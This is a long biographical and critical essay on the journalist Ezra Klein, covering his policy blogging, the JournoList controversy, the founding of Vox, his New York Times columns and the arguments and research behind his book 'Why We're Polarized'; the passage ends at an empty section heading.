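# Ezra Klein: from policy blogger and Vox co-founder to New York Times columnist

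## From personal blog to Wonkblog, 2003–2013

Ezra Klein (born 1984) is an American journalist who writes a column and hosts a podcast for the New York Times. He started a blog as a student that almost nobody read, and within ten years he was running one of the busiest parts of the Washington Post's website. His career is of interest mainly because he bet early that ordinary readers would follow the details of government if a writer explained them well, and later took the same approach in a news company, two books and a long run of work on artificial intelligence.

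### A student blog

Klein started blogging in 2003 at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where the student newspaper had turned him down. He supported the Iraq war on a very anti-war campus, though he soon changed his mind, and wanted former senator Gary Hart to run for president. About 30 people a day read the blog, he told Matt Welch, who profiled him in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The boy in the bubble* (2012). One reader was Joe Trippi, a Democratic strategist helping to build Howard Dean's presidential campaign. Trippi brought him into the campaign, and Klein spent that summer working for Dean in Vermont. He hated it because, he told Welch, campaign work meant putting somebody else's policy views ahead of his own. Around that time he began to take journalism more seriously.

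At first, Klein saw journalism as tied to his party's fortunes. He joined the liberal blog Pandagon, spent the summer of 2004 as an unpaid intern at the Washington Monthly, a small political magazine, and campaigned for John Kerry. By the time Kerry lost, Klein had about 25,000 readers a month, according to *Ezra Klein*, a New Republic profile whose writer followed him around Washington in late 2012. In a November 2004 interview with the website LAist, Klein said that media able to "sustain and propel progressivism" mattered more than any single elected official.

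Klein's writing changed direction in April 2005, after he had transferred to UCLA. He mentioned a think tank's health care report on his blog, and his readers began arguing about Canada. Klein knew nothing about Canadian health care, so he checked out a stack of library books and spent a week posting daily summaries of how Canada, France, England, Germany and Japan deliver care. He later compared the posts to Wikipedia entries, but he had enjoyed writing them and readers found them useful. He told Welch that this was when he began to work out what he likes to write about.

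### What policy blogging was

The American Prospect, a liberal magazine in Washington, hired Klein as a writing fellow later in 2005, and in December 2007 he moved his blog there full time. He was a policy blogger, writing frequent posts that explained legislation, budgets and research rather than campaigns and personalities. Policy bloggers typically started from a document, such as a cost estimate or an academic paper, summarized it and argued about its implications.

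This differed in subject from the political reporting of the time. Klein complained in the Prospect in January 2009 that editors want "heroes and villains", even though budget officials' numbers can determine whether a reform passes. His example was the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills will cost. Senator Ron Wyden had told him that the history of health reform was one of Congress members sending bills there to die.

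Policy bloggers were also more willing than reporters to reach a verdict, such as that one side had its figures wrong. Klein and other liberal bloggers of his generation believed that the press had failed before the Iraq war because, as he told Welch, reporters felt they had to "pretend the truth always was in the middle".

In June 2007, Klein asked his readers for links to bloggers who followed political science and got almost no response. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Embrace the Wonk*, many economists were already blogging, but most political scientists were not. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, noticed Klein's request and took it as a clear sign of demand.

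### Explaining health care reform, 2009–2010

Steven Pearlstein, a business columnist at the Post, read Klein's Prospect blog on a friend's advice and sent samples to the managing editor, Raju Narisetti. Narisetti hired Klein as the paper's first pure blogger on politics and economics, and he started in May 2009, days after turning 25. According to Washingtonian's *Post Watch Whiz Kid on the Block* (2010), he was soon publishing about 20 posts a day over ten hours, with an assistant sending him clippings, and his blog frequently drew more hits than any other on the paper's site.

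He arrived as Congress took up the bill that became the Affordable Care Act. In a series for newcomers, he explained the Congressional Budget Office, the tax break for employer-provided insurance, and the "public plan", a proposed government insurer that would compete with private ones. The Stranger's *Health Care Reform for Beginners* recommended the series to people who wanted to support reform but would have needed a long search to define its terms.

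The entry on the public plan illustrates his method. Klein (2009), in *Health Care Reform for Beginners*, began with the failed reform of 1994, which had taught liberals not to threaten coverage that people already had. That ruled out replacing private insurance. Yet private insurers, he wrote, compete to cover the well and avoid the sick, and Medicare, the public program for older Americans, holds costs down better. A public plan was an attempt to address both concerns by letting people keep their insurance while offering a public alternative. The entry was informative for beginners but not neutral, because Klein stated without qualification that public insurance was more efficient, a point the two parties disputed.

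On cost, Klein used figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, the congressional body that estimates the effects of tax law. Outside the Beltway's *Healthcare Reform* quoted a passage in which he asked readers to imagine a mortgage growing by 10 percent a year on an income growing by 3 percent. After ten years, the payment would be about 2.6 times its original size and the income only 1.3 times. Similarly, the House bill's surtax on the rich would cover the first decade, but the committee projected that the cost of expanded coverage would rise by 9 percent a year, and after that decade spending would exceed the revenue from the tax.

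In September 2009 a blogger at Crooks and Liars (2009) discussed Klein's analysis of how the parts of the health care bill depended on one another. A mandate requires nearly everyone to hold insurance, which lets Congress reform the insurance market, and subsidies make the mandate affordable. If Congress cuts the subsidies to save money, people must buy insurance they cannot afford. Klein expected a deal along roughly those lines, but the blogger thought such a deal would be no victory at all.

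In July 2009 Klein worried in print that the public did not much support the core of reform, because its benefits to the average American were not obvious and he could describe them only in "a long answer". Mickey Kaus, a Slate blogger who had long needled him, reprinted the passage under the heading *Ezra Klein, Concern Troll* (2009). The term is internet slang for someone who undermines a cause while claiming to worry about it.

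### The charge against Joe Lieberman

In December 2009 news broke that Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut would filibuster the health care bill if it let uninsured people aged 55 to 64 buy into Medicare. Democrats needed his vote. Lieberman had lost the 2006 Democratic primary to a candidate backed by liberals, and on December 14 Klein wrote that he seemed "willing to cause the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people" to settle that score. The post first said "directly cause", but Klein removed "directly" after publication, as Reason's *Joe Lieberman* noted.

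The number was based on an Urban Institute estimate that lack of insurance had contributed to 137,000 deaths between 2000 and 2006, including 22,000 in 2006. At the 2006 rate, the total would reach 200,000 in about nine years. So the charge was accurate only if the whole bill failed, nothing replaced it for about a decade, and coverage would have prevented most of those deaths.

Charles Lane, a colleague at the Post, called Klein's blog entry an "outrageous smear". Lane wrote that Lieberman was on record as favoring wider coverage and opposed only the public option and the Medicare buy-in, and that Klein's reasoning worked only if there was a single conceivable way to insure people. Klein answered that he had made "a statement of consequences", not an accusation of murder. In *Klein smears Lieberman on health care*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan rejected this defense, pointing out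 that the words "seems willing" are about motive and that Klein could not know Lieberman's. Nyhan added that the senator had killed one compromise, not the bill, and that the same logic would condemn any member who had threatened to vote no, including many liberals.

Klein also had defenders. The Post columnist E. J. Dionne agreed that Lieberman's opposition was unprincipled, and a health economics blogger wrote in The Incidental Economist's *Ezra Klein vs. Joe Lieberman* that Klein had supported his claim with credible data and the political record. The New Republic's *Joe Lieberman Is Not What His Enemies Say He Is* responded mostly with a personal testimonial to the senator's conscience and did not address the estimate.

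Nyhan's objection seems decisive, because even a defensible death estimate is not evidence of what a senator wants. Congress passed the law in March 2010 without the buy-in. Klein later said he regretted the phrasing, and in February 2011 he wrote that medical care does less for health than people suppose, since poorer people die sooner even in countries that cover everyone. That also makes it harder to estimate preventable deaths from the number of uninsured people.

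### JournoList

The other dispute of these years concerned JournoList, a private email forum that Klein founded in February 2007, while at the Prospect. It grew to about 400 left-leaning journalists, academics and policy specialists. PJ Media's *Two Journalists In One!* (2010) quoted his account of its two membership rules. Nobody who worked for the government could join, and members had to fall between nonpartisan and liberal. He wrote that he disliked the second rule but thought members could not talk freely without it.

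Politico described the list in a March 2009 report, which CBS News also ran under the title *JournoList*. Klein called it simply a place where journalists and policy wonks could "discuss issues freely". Some members said off the record that it had greatly helped their work.

In June 2010, somebody leaked emails in which Dave Weigel, who covered the conservative movement for the Post, had insulted conservatives including Matt Drudge and Ron Paul. Weigel apologized and resigned the next day, according to Nieman Lab. Klein shut Journolist down on June 25. In his announcement, quoted in Mediaite's *Ezra Klein Shuts Down Journolist In Wake Of Dave Weigel Resignation*, he wrote that he was proud of having started the list and denied that anyone on it had done anything wrong.

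The Daily Caller, Tucker Carlson's conservative website, then began publishing selections from the archive. *JournoList*, a Christian Science Monitor report (Jonsson, 2010), put the archive at 25,000 entries. In one entry, the reporter Spencer Ackerman, angry about coverage of Barack Obama's former pastor, urged the other members to pick a prominent conservative and call him a racist. Carlson wrote that members had worked to coordinate talking points for Democrats, especially Obama. His site also reported that members had included campaign veterans and future or former officials, in a passage that the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2010) reproduced.

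Members denied any such coordination. Jonathan Chait of The New Republic said most people ignored most threads, and Joe Klein of Time (no relation) said the only joint action the list agreed on was meeting at a bar. Ezra Klein added that he had supported Carlson's earlier request to join, with access to the full archive, but that the members had voted it down.

The published messages show some members proposing a common line, but not the list adopting one. The Daily Caller printed excerpts rather than whole threads, so outsiders could not see who had objected. The second membership rule is harder to defend. Klein had said of the list that "the emphasis is on empiricism, not ideology", yet he admitted people partly by their ideology. Welch also found it odd that a critic of Washington's clubbiness had organized a salon of like-minded professionals. The list did Klein little harm, and by Welch's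 account his rise sped up afterwards.

### Wonkblog and the insider question

In September 2011 the Post relaunched Klein's blog as Wonkblog. Klein had once written the blog alone, but by the time of the New Republic profile it had a staff of five and more than four million page views a month. The magazine first reported that figure as unique visitors, then corrected it to page views, which are not comparable to the 25,000 readers of 2004. A Post colleague told the magazine that Klein had enough traffic to end any argument with senior editors. The economist Paul Krugman said he often went to the blog to quickly grasp the facts on a policy.

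Klein's case for all this was partly commercial, since policy had been "an underserved market", and partly civic. He told the magazine that reporters overrate individuals and underrate Washington as a system, especially Congress. He described their focus on gaffes as "a deep embarrassment". He argued that people who have never learned how a machine works cannot fix it when it breaks. The traffic is good evidence for the commercial case. There is much less evidence for the civic one, because page views measure visits rather than understanding, and Klein himself worried in July 2009 that the public remained lukewarm about a reform he was explaining every day.

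Both profiles questioned how close he had become to the people he wrote about. A White House official told The New Republic that "the president talks to Ezra", and a friend recalled Klein and his wife spending most of an evening at a Washington party with Obama's economic adviser Gene Sperling. The magazine also noted that he was a registered Democrat who presented himself as a follower of data. Klein replied that he did not hide his conclusions. He said he could easily imagine a responsible Republican president, perhaps even Mitt Romney, and that many people who thought they agreed with him would then find they did not. Welch called him "arguably the prototypical insider in the Age of Obama", though Welch edited the libertarian magazine Reason and acknowledged having sparred with Klein in public.

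In November 2011 Klein spoke to the chiefs of staff of Democratic senators about the "supercommittee", a group of legislators then failing to agree on a budget deal. The media blog FishbowlDC called this a breach of journalistic ethics. *Ezra Klein Isn’t a Reporter*, a post on the rival blog Outside the Beltway, replied that an opinion columnist may share opinions with whomever he likes, and that nobody could mistake Klein's politics. That is a reasonable defense of a columnist, but Klein had told Washingtonian that he was "an opinionated reporter", and by 2012 the Post's ombudsman was asking whether his analysis belonged on the front page. The press critic Jay Rosen, writing at PressThink in January 2014, thought it did. The Post classified Klein as an opinion columnist in the business section while treating him as one of its main political journalists, and Rosen believed this ambiguity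 had let the editors modernize the paper without a "holy war over news vs. opinion".

Critics on the left made nearly the opposite complaint. Ryan Cooper wrote in the Washington Monthly in 2012 that success had made Klein "bloodless, ponderous, and scrupulously nonpartisan to a fault". Jacobin's satirical *Revolt of the Wonks* (2013) cast the liberal data bloggers as the new "Very Serious People", a phrase Bush-era bloggers had used to mock pompous supporters of the Iraq war. By then, Klein's own view of the insiders had worsened. He wrote to Welch that the people in charge were not just wrong or bought off but quite often did not know what they were doing, and that he found this "fairly radicalizing". He left the Post in January 2014 to start Vox.

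## Vox and the move to the New York Times, 2014–2026

### The proposal to the Post

Klein began planning a new kind of news site in mid-2013 with Melissa Bell, a colleague at the Post, and Matthew Yglesias, a blogger at Slate. Jeff Bezos's purchase of the Post put the plan on hold, Klein said in a BuzzFeed News Q&A, and they returned to it that fall. According to a Politico report that Nieman Lab quoted, Klein asked the Post for an independent explanatory site with more than three dozen staff and a multiyear budget above $10 million. Bezos and the publisher, Katharine Weymouth, never offered an alternative figure.

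Bezos took most of the criticism for losing Klein, but in Washingtonian's *Katharine Weymouth Defends Decision Not to Fund Ezra Klein's New Venture* (2014), Weymouth said the decision was hers. She had sent Bezos the proposal with her refusal and heard nothing back. She said Klein's site would have been completely separate from the Post and would have used up resources without building the paper, but that she would have looked differently at a plan to keep Wonkblog inside it. Paul Krugman responded on his blog with "You idiots!", and other commentators recalled the two Post journalists who had left to start Politico.

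Weymouth's caution was reasonable given the available figures. The Post counted an average of 2.7 million visitors a month to Wonkblog in 2013, and Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic called its reported page views "downright modest". Nieman Lab doubted that policy explainers could attract enough advertising to pay for such a large staff. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Klein's announcement of the new site did not mention a business model.

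Klein's backer was Vox Media, which owned the sports network SB Nation and the technology site The Verge. He wanted its designers and its publishing software, Chorus, and told BuzzFeed News that he would only work with a partner who could make the product better than he could. He also said he was building a full news site that would cover sports and science as well as policy, not a "super Wonkblog". Vox opened on April 6, 2014, with a staff of about 20 and Klein as editor-in-chief. The founders admitted in their introductory post that the site was not "anywhere near complete" (quoted in Beaujon, 2014).

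### News without background

Vox practiced explanatory journalism, which aims mainly to give readers the background they need to understand the news. In the announcement reproduced in Beaujon's *Vox Media backs new Ezra Klein publication*, Klein wrote that journalists were better than ever at telling people what was happening but poor at supplying the context. He argued that they treated newness as a virtue when it was "a painful compromise", made because a printed newspaper has room for little beyond the day's developments. The web has no such limit, but newsrooms had adopted software that kept the old routine, so readers who came late to a story found a stream of updates and no place to start. Jay Rosen made a similar argument in PressThink's *Keep me informed*, writing that news arrives on a schedule that suits "the manufacturers of news".

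Later research supports much of this. Thorson (2018), in *Contextual Fact-Checking*, found that less than 1 percent of broadcast stories and less than 6 percent of print stories about the US national debt mentioned who the money was owed to. She then ran an experiment in which people read a short article about a Trump budget proposal, some with a box giving the size of the debt, the main creditors and the interest. Among those who saw the box, 43 percent believed that China held more than half of the debt, compared with 60 percent of those who did not. The true share was about 8 percent. The share who thought that interest took up more than half of the federal budget was 41 percent with the box and 70 percent without it. Readers of both parties rated the article no more biased with the box than without it.

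In *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Trexler tested how the arrangement of a news story affects what readers learn. In his experiment, 2,233 American adults read three news articles and answered four questions about each. Every version of an article contained the same four body paragraphs, but Trexler changed their order, the headline and some phrases in the introduction. One version led with what the story meant for policy and democracy. Others used common news styles, leading with partisan conflict, insider jargon or predictions, or using a clickbait headline. With unlimited time, readers answered only about 0.1 fewer of the four questions correctly when an article used one of these common styles. With a 30-second limit, they answered 0.64 fewer correctly, and the drop was largest among people who followed politics least.

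Trexler acknowledges that part of that effect is mechanical, because the questions covered material that the policy version put first. Neither experiment tested Vox, and both used short texts that participants were paid or asked to read. The experiments are good evidence that missing background leaves people misinformed and that a few clear sentences can help, but weaker evidence that people will seek out a long explainer, as Vox bet they would.

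### Card stacks, podcasts and video

Vox built the card stack around this diagnosis. Each stack was a set of bright yellow index cards on a subject such as Bitcoin or Pope Francis, and each card answered one question in plain English. A reporter writing about the Affordable Care Act could link the words "insurance exchange" to the card that explained them, and an editor could update that card once for every story that used it. In May 2015 Vox let other sites embed the stacks, and the Washington bureau of the newspaper chain McClatchy began adding them to stories it sent to its local papers, according to Poynter (2015).

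The cards took a lot of work to maintain because every new subject added facts that could go out of date, and Nieman Lab asked how Vox would know which stacks needed attention. In August 2016 Klein said on his podcast that the cards had once taken up about 75 percent of the founders' thinking. He said he was still proud of them, but "they're not going to change the whole game". In Digiday's *Two years in, Vox.com reconsiders its ‘card stacks’*, Bell said that teachers and students had found them useful, but that no single product could fix a confusing news system. She also said that publishers were finding audiences two to four times larger on outside platforms such as Facebook than on their own websites. That was a serious problem for a format designed to improve a web page, and Vox later dropped it.

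The formats that lasted were ones that worked outside Vox's website. Vox began making explanatory videos for YouTube in 2014, and its channel had more than 12.5 million subscribers by February 2025. In October 2015 Klein, Yglesias and the health reporter Sarah Kliff started The Weeds, a podcast about the details of policy, and the daily podcast Today, Explained later became one of the company's main shows. Explained, a Netflix series with Klein as an executive producer, began in May 2018 and covered one subject per episode. Other experiments were short-lived, including Vox Quick Hits, a daily podcast of very short episodes that ended in September 2021.

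Vox had 8.2 million unique visitors in July 2014 and an estimated 19.7 million in October 2021, so explanatory journalism clearly reached well beyond Wonkblog's readers. It is harder to tell whether it would have paid for itself at the Post. In May 2026 James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems bought about half of Vox Media's assets, including Vox, for around $300 million, but that price covered several businesses.

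Klein was unsure how much of its intended audience Vox had reached. He told Nieman Lab in January 2017 that voters had learned a great deal about Donald Trump's tweets and Hillary Clinton's emails but almost nothing about Trump's tax plan or Clinton's preschool plan. He thought the main division among readers was between news junkies and everybody else, and that the "interest bubble" was harder to escape than the partisan one, a problem he did not think Vox had fully solved.

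### Neutral explanation or liberal judgment

Conservatives objected to Vox from its first week. Klein's opening essay for the site, "How politics makes us stupid", lamented that ideology overrides evidence, and The Federalist's *How Vox Makes Us Stupid* (2014) replied that the evidence in Vox's articles always seemed to match liberal views. Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry, a columnist at The Week, called much of the site "partisan commentary in question-and-answer disguise", a line the Washington Monthly quoted while disputing his wider argument. Gobry's colleague Damon Linker found stories that were "almost a parody of liberal faux-neutrality", according to the Claremont Review of Books' *You Will Be Made to Understand Donald Trump and Oppositional Journalism*.

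Vox's video of its early 2015 interview with Barack Obama showed charts sliding in beside him as he spoke. Lowry (2015), in *The Olympian pose of Vox Obama*, mocked the video for portraying Obama as the only rational man in town, with data to prove his points. The charts may well have been accurate, but Vox was helping Obama make his arguments by illustrating them.

Critics on the left had the same complaint about different articles. Fredrik deBoer, a socialist writer, objected to a calculator that Vox published during the 2016 Democratic primary, which showed households how much more tax they would pay under each candidate's plans but not what those plans would save them elsewhere. The omission hurt Bernie Sanders most, because he wanted taxes to replace the premiums that people were paying to private insurers. Current Affairs' *Explaining It All To You* (2016) used the case in a long attack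 on Vox, and argued that many political disputes are not about facts. A chart showing that the Affordable Care Act reduced the number of uninsured people does not answer someone who thinks that requiring people to buy insurance is unjustified coercion.

Current Affairs also pointed to plain mistakes. The sports site Deadspin had collected 48 of them in 2014, including a reference to a nonexistent bridge between Gaza and the West Bank. Deadspin's Kevin Draper attributed them to young writers covering too many subjects too quickly. In Crooked Timber's *The Historovox Complex*, the political theorist Corey Robin worried that explanatory journalists' reliance on scholars encouraged academics to fit long stretches of history to the partisan concerns of the week.

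In the 2017 interview, Klein answered the charge of bias by saying of Vox, "We don't think of ourselves as on the left". He said its reporters studied their subjects and wrote up their conclusions, which were often center-left, sometimes center-right, and had annoyed many Sanders supporters. He also said its audience leaned only a bit left. After moving to the Times, he took a different line in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Journalist Ezra Klein on fact, opinion and when to take yourself out*, saying that he trusted transparency more than objectivity. "I'm not objective", he said, and he doubted that anybody was, but he could make his views plain so that listeners could work out where they differed from him.

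The later answer is better, but it works more easily for a writer than for a website. Readers who know Klein's politics can allow for them, but someone using a tax calculator sees only a number and can't tell what its makers chose to leave out. By the standard Klein set for himself at the Times, Vox should have been more willing to admit in 2017 that its staff mostly shared a point of view. The critics also went too far, since a liberal writer can still explain a bill correctly, and plenty at Vox was simply informative.

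### From editor to columnist

Klein started The Ezra Klein Show, a podcast of long interviews, at Vox in early 2016. In September 2017 he handed over the role of editor-in-chief to Lauren Williams and became editor-at-large, which left him more time for his own work. On November 20, 2020, he announced that he was joining the Times as a columnist and podcast host. Williams was also leaving, and Yglesias had left a week earlier to start a newsletter. Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) described Klein and Williams as part of a run of media executives giving up management for more hands-on work. Vox ended its version of Klein's show, and he relaunched it at the Times in 2021.

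Klein no longer had to hire people, choose formats or worry about a whole site's traffic. He told WPR that social media had made newsrooms' coverage more alike, because all the editors were on Twitter and Facebook and could see which subjects were popular. He wanted his show to be more idiosyncratic. He chose subjects he was already thinking about, while paying attention to the balance between hard political subjects and novelists, philosophers or animal intelligence. He said it had taken him a long time to trust his own interests over what listeners might expect from a news program.

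He also distinguished his column, in which he tries to persuade readers, from his podcast, which is "much more exploratory". Vox had tended to blend these two kinds of work. He said that a columnist has to earn an opinion through reporting, and that he had not done so on Israel and Gaza. He had recorded many episodes on the war but written only one piece, about generational politics in the United States, because he did not consider himself expert enough. He thought he would struggle to interview guests he disagreed with if he could not "empathically find" himself in them.

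When Klein moved to the Times, it published his work as opinion. That settled the old argument about whether he was a reporter or an opinion writer, and critics could focus on whether he was right.

### The case against Biden's candidacy

On February 16, 2024, Klein published an audio essay arguing that Joe Biden should not run for reelection. He thought Biden had been a good president and could still do the job, but doubted he was up to the campaign. Biden was 81, was behind or level with Trump in most polls, and had turned down the customary Super Bowl interview. A special counsel had just written that a jury would probably see him as an elderly man with a poor memory. Klein wanted Democrats to persuade Biden to step aside and then let the delegates choose a nominee at the August convention in Chicago, as parties had done before the modern primary system. He followed the essay with an episode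 on how such a convention would work.

Klein was likely to be heard within the Biden administration. An analysis by the British digital strategist Rob Blackie had found that he was among the political writers its staff most commonly followed on Twitter. But many Democrats thought the plan was a fantasy. Biden was winning the primaries easily and no major rival had come forward. An open convention could have split the party a few weeks before voting began, especially if delegates passed over Kamala Harris, the first Black woman to serve as vice president.

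Biden's halting performance in a debate with Trump on June 27 turned the party against his candidacy, and he withdrew on July 21. Klein had identified the weakness four months before most Democratic leaders would discuss it in public. That does not show that he caused the withdrawal, since elected Democrats had mostly ignored his advice until the debate. The party also never tried his remedy. Biden endorsed Harris, who secured enough delegates for the nomination within about two days and lost to Trump in November. The result cannot show whether an earlier contest would have produced a stronger candidate, as Klein's supporters can argue, or a more divided party, as his critics can.

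### The Charlie Kirk column

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a founder of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA, during an event at a Utah university. Klein's column the next day was headlined "Charlie Kirk Was Practicing Politics the Right Way". Klein wrote that Kirk had gone to campuses and argued with anyone who would talk to him, and that people who disliked his beliefs could still admire that. He added that liberalism "could use more of his moxie and fearlessness". He condemned the killing as part of a rise in political violence that threatened people on every side.

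Ta-Nehisi Coates, an author known for his writing on race, answered in Vanity Fair. He set out what Kirk had said about Black people, Muslims, immigrants and transgender people, and argued that Klein had praised the form of Kirk's politics by leaving out its content. He compared this to how white Americans honored Confederate leaders after the Civil War while forgetting what those leaders had fought for. Carrie Baker, a professor at Smith College, wrote that Kirk had not practiced politics the right way, because he had tried to intimidate academics out of speaking publicly. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thought Klein was answering objections to his portrait of Kirk with general statements about political violence.

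Klein invited Coates onto his show later that month. Klein said he had written just after a murder, when many people were grieving, and had wanted to recognize something in Kirk that they valued. His larger argument was that liberals had been losing power and the people they hoped to protect were suffering as a result, so liberals needed to find ways of talking to voters they had given up on. Coates did not object to talking to opponents, but he held that some limits must stay fixed, including one against treating other people as less than human, and that a writer has a duty to tell the truth about the dead.

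Klein's argument for persuasion is strong, but it does not justify the headline. He could have condemned the murder and urged liberals to debate on hostile campuses without making Kirk the model. Kirk's open debates were one part of his political work, and Baker's objection concerns another part, which the column did not consider. This omission was an unusual lapse for a journalist who had spent his career complaining that the news leaves out the background.

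Klein remained a Times columnist and the host of his show after the dispute, and still held both roles in 2026. In May 2026 he interviewed the historian Helena Rosenblatt for an episode titled "The Book That Changed How I Think About Liberalism".

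## The arguments of his two books: "Why We're Polarized" and "Abundance"

Klein has written two books about why American government so often fails to act. *Why We're Polarized* (January 2020) traces the problem to the party system and the Constitution, while *Abundance* (March 2025), written with Derek Thompson of The Atlantic, traces it to the habits of liberals. The first book offers few opinions about what should happen. Klein told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), that his wife, the journalist Annie Lowrey, had complained that the book was all description, and that her remark stayed with him.

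### How the parties sorted

Polarization is the movement of voters and parties into two increasingly different camps that distrust each other. Klein starts in the mid-twentieth century, when the Democratic Party held both northern liberals and southern segregationists, and the Republican Party had a liberal wing. Political scientists of the time complained that the parties were too alike. Members of Congress often made deals across party lines, but Klein stresses that southern Democrats cooperated with their own party on condition that it left racial segregation alone.

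The Civil Rights Act of 1964 broke that bargain. Over the following decades, white southern conservatives moved to the Republicans and liberals everywhere moved to the Democrats. Religion and place then lined up with ideology and race. Democrats became the party of cities, secular voters and most racial minorities, while white Christians and rural voters became the core of the Republican Party.

Klein then turns to psychology. He draws on Henri Tajfel, who divided British schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds and found that they gave more money to their own group, sometimes choosing a smaller total payment to beat the other group. If people do that for a meaningless group, Klein reasons, they will do it far more readily for a party that matches their race, church and town. He calls the result a "mega-identity", a term from the political scientist Lilliana Mason. An election loss then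 feels like a defeat for everything a voter belongs to, and fewer people have a friend or a church on the other side to soften it.

Politicians and journalists adapted to this public and divided it further. Crooked Timber's *Why We’re Polarized, Part 1* (2022) described this "vicious feedback loop" as the book's central claim. In the media, competition for attention drives the loop. People who dislike politics can now watch or read something else, so political outlets compete for those who care most, and audience data shows editors what those readers click on. Klein had run a newsroom that depended on the same data. A later Crooked Timber post noted that he discusses the media before any other institution.

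Campaigns went through a similar change. After the 2000 election, Matthew Dowd, a strategist for George W. Bush, calculated that persuadable voters had shrunk from 22 percent of the electorate to 7 percent in about two decades. Bush's 2004 campaign put more effort into turning out committed Republicans. Candidates have less reason to sound moderate when they need to turn out supporters more than they need to persuade other voters.

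The last step in Klein's argument is deadlock. A bill needs the House, the president and usually 60 of 100 senators, and each can block the others. This system worked tolerably when the parties were ideologically mixed, because a president could find allies in both. With unified parties, the minority does better by refusing to help, since voters tend to blame the majority for failure. To show how far this can go within the rules, Klein cites the Republican Senate's refusal in 2016 to consider Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. His view, as Commonweal summarized it, is that American political institutions cannot function under these conditions. He proposed changes including ending the filibuster and making Congress more proportional. Several reviewers who liked his diagnosis found his remedies modest or unlikely.

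### The gun control experiment

Much of this depends on the idea that people reason to protect their group. Klein had made that case in "How politics makes us stupid", his 2014 opening essay for Vox, using an experiment led by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. Kahan, Peters and colleagues had posted the results in September 2013 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*.

Kahan wanted to know why Americans disagree about facts that researchers can study. If the cause is poor understanding of evidence, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. They should disagree more if the cause is that people protect their standing with friends and allies, because skill with numbers helps them find support for what their side believes.

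He and his colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numerical skill and then a table of invented results. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream. Others saw data on cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, set out the figures for one version of the gun problem:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
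|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The subjects did not see the last column and had to work it out. Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with the ban (about 75 percent) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (about 84 percent), so the correct answer is that cities with the ban were more likely to see a decrease. A quick look suggests that the ban increased crime, because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107. In the other version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the answer. They did the same with the skin cream.

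The problem was hard, and 59 percent of the subjects got it wrong. In the skin cream version, skill with numbers helped Democrats and Republicans equally, and about 75 percent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. In the gun version, only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth did. Kahan and colleagues estimated that less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points. Numerate liberals seem to have done the division when the quick answer was that the ban increased crime and stopped at the quick answer when it was that the ban reduced crime, while numerate conservatives seem to have done the reverse.

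Kahan thought people were being sensible, not stupid, when they sided with their group, even if the country suffered. One person's opinion about a gun law changes no policy, but someone with the wrong opinion can lose friends or work. In *Hey stupid, no we don’t mean you* (2014), the Jesuit magazine America joked that Klein's essay was a clever way to "challenge and flatter readers at the same time".

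Later researchers have mostly confirmed that people read data better when it favors their side, but have mostly failed to confirm that numerical skill makes this bias worse. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found the bias but no increase among more numerate people. Kahan fairly objected that their sample was smaller and less varied than his, in emails published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). That objection does not apply to the best later test, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). It used Kahan's numbers with 2,355 people from a representative panel, which the researchers had checked with one of the original authors was good enough, and covered five subjects, including gun control. People were 9.3 points more likely to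 answer correctly when the result suited their politics, and numerical skill improved accuracy by the same amount whether it suited them or not. On gun control, the less numerate half showed the clear bias.

An Australian team did replicate Kahan's finding, and Yu and Opfer found it among 1,000 Americans when they sorted people by their prior opinion of gun control, though not when they sorted them by party and ideology. Still, the most memorable claim in Klein's 2014 essay, that cleverness makes partisans worse, looks doubtful. The argument in his book does not depend on this claim, because it requires only that identity affects how people read evidence.

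Recent experiments are also more encouraging for explanatory journalism than his essay was. Yu and Opfer found that accuracy was 75 percent higher when they drew the same data on number lines. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by adding percentages to the table, although written instructions for calculating them helped only slightly. Baker and colleagues found in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020) that choosing easier numbers did not work. Doing the calculation for readers seems to matter, and that was a large part of what Klein's explainers did.

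### Who "we" are

Political scientists objected mainly to the "we" in the title of "Why We're Polarized." Dan Hopkins, reviewing the book for the Washington Post, accepted the feedback loop but thought the divided "we" might be a smaller group than Klein suggested. A research review by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) supports him, finding that American voters are less ideologically polarized than they think, and that the most politically engaged people are the most mistaken about this.

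This is a serious objection, because Klein often draws conclusions about the country from evidence about activists. A conservative Democrat who becomes a Republican makes the parties more different without changing any opinions. Voters can also intensely dislike the other party while agreeing with many of its supporters on policy. Klein's account of Congress mostly holds, since the people who vote in primaries and donate to candidates are politically engaged. But if most voters still overlap on policy, there is more room for compromise than Klein implies.

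Klein had written that Americans disagreed a lot about climate change but hardly at all about whether the H1N1 flu was a problem. In April 2020, Stone (2020) wrote in *“Why We’re Polarized” is great. Here’s what it misses* that the flu example already seemed quaint, because the response to the coronavirus had become highly polarized. It was a bad example, but the polarized response to the pandemic fit Klein's theory rather well.

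### From subsidies to supply

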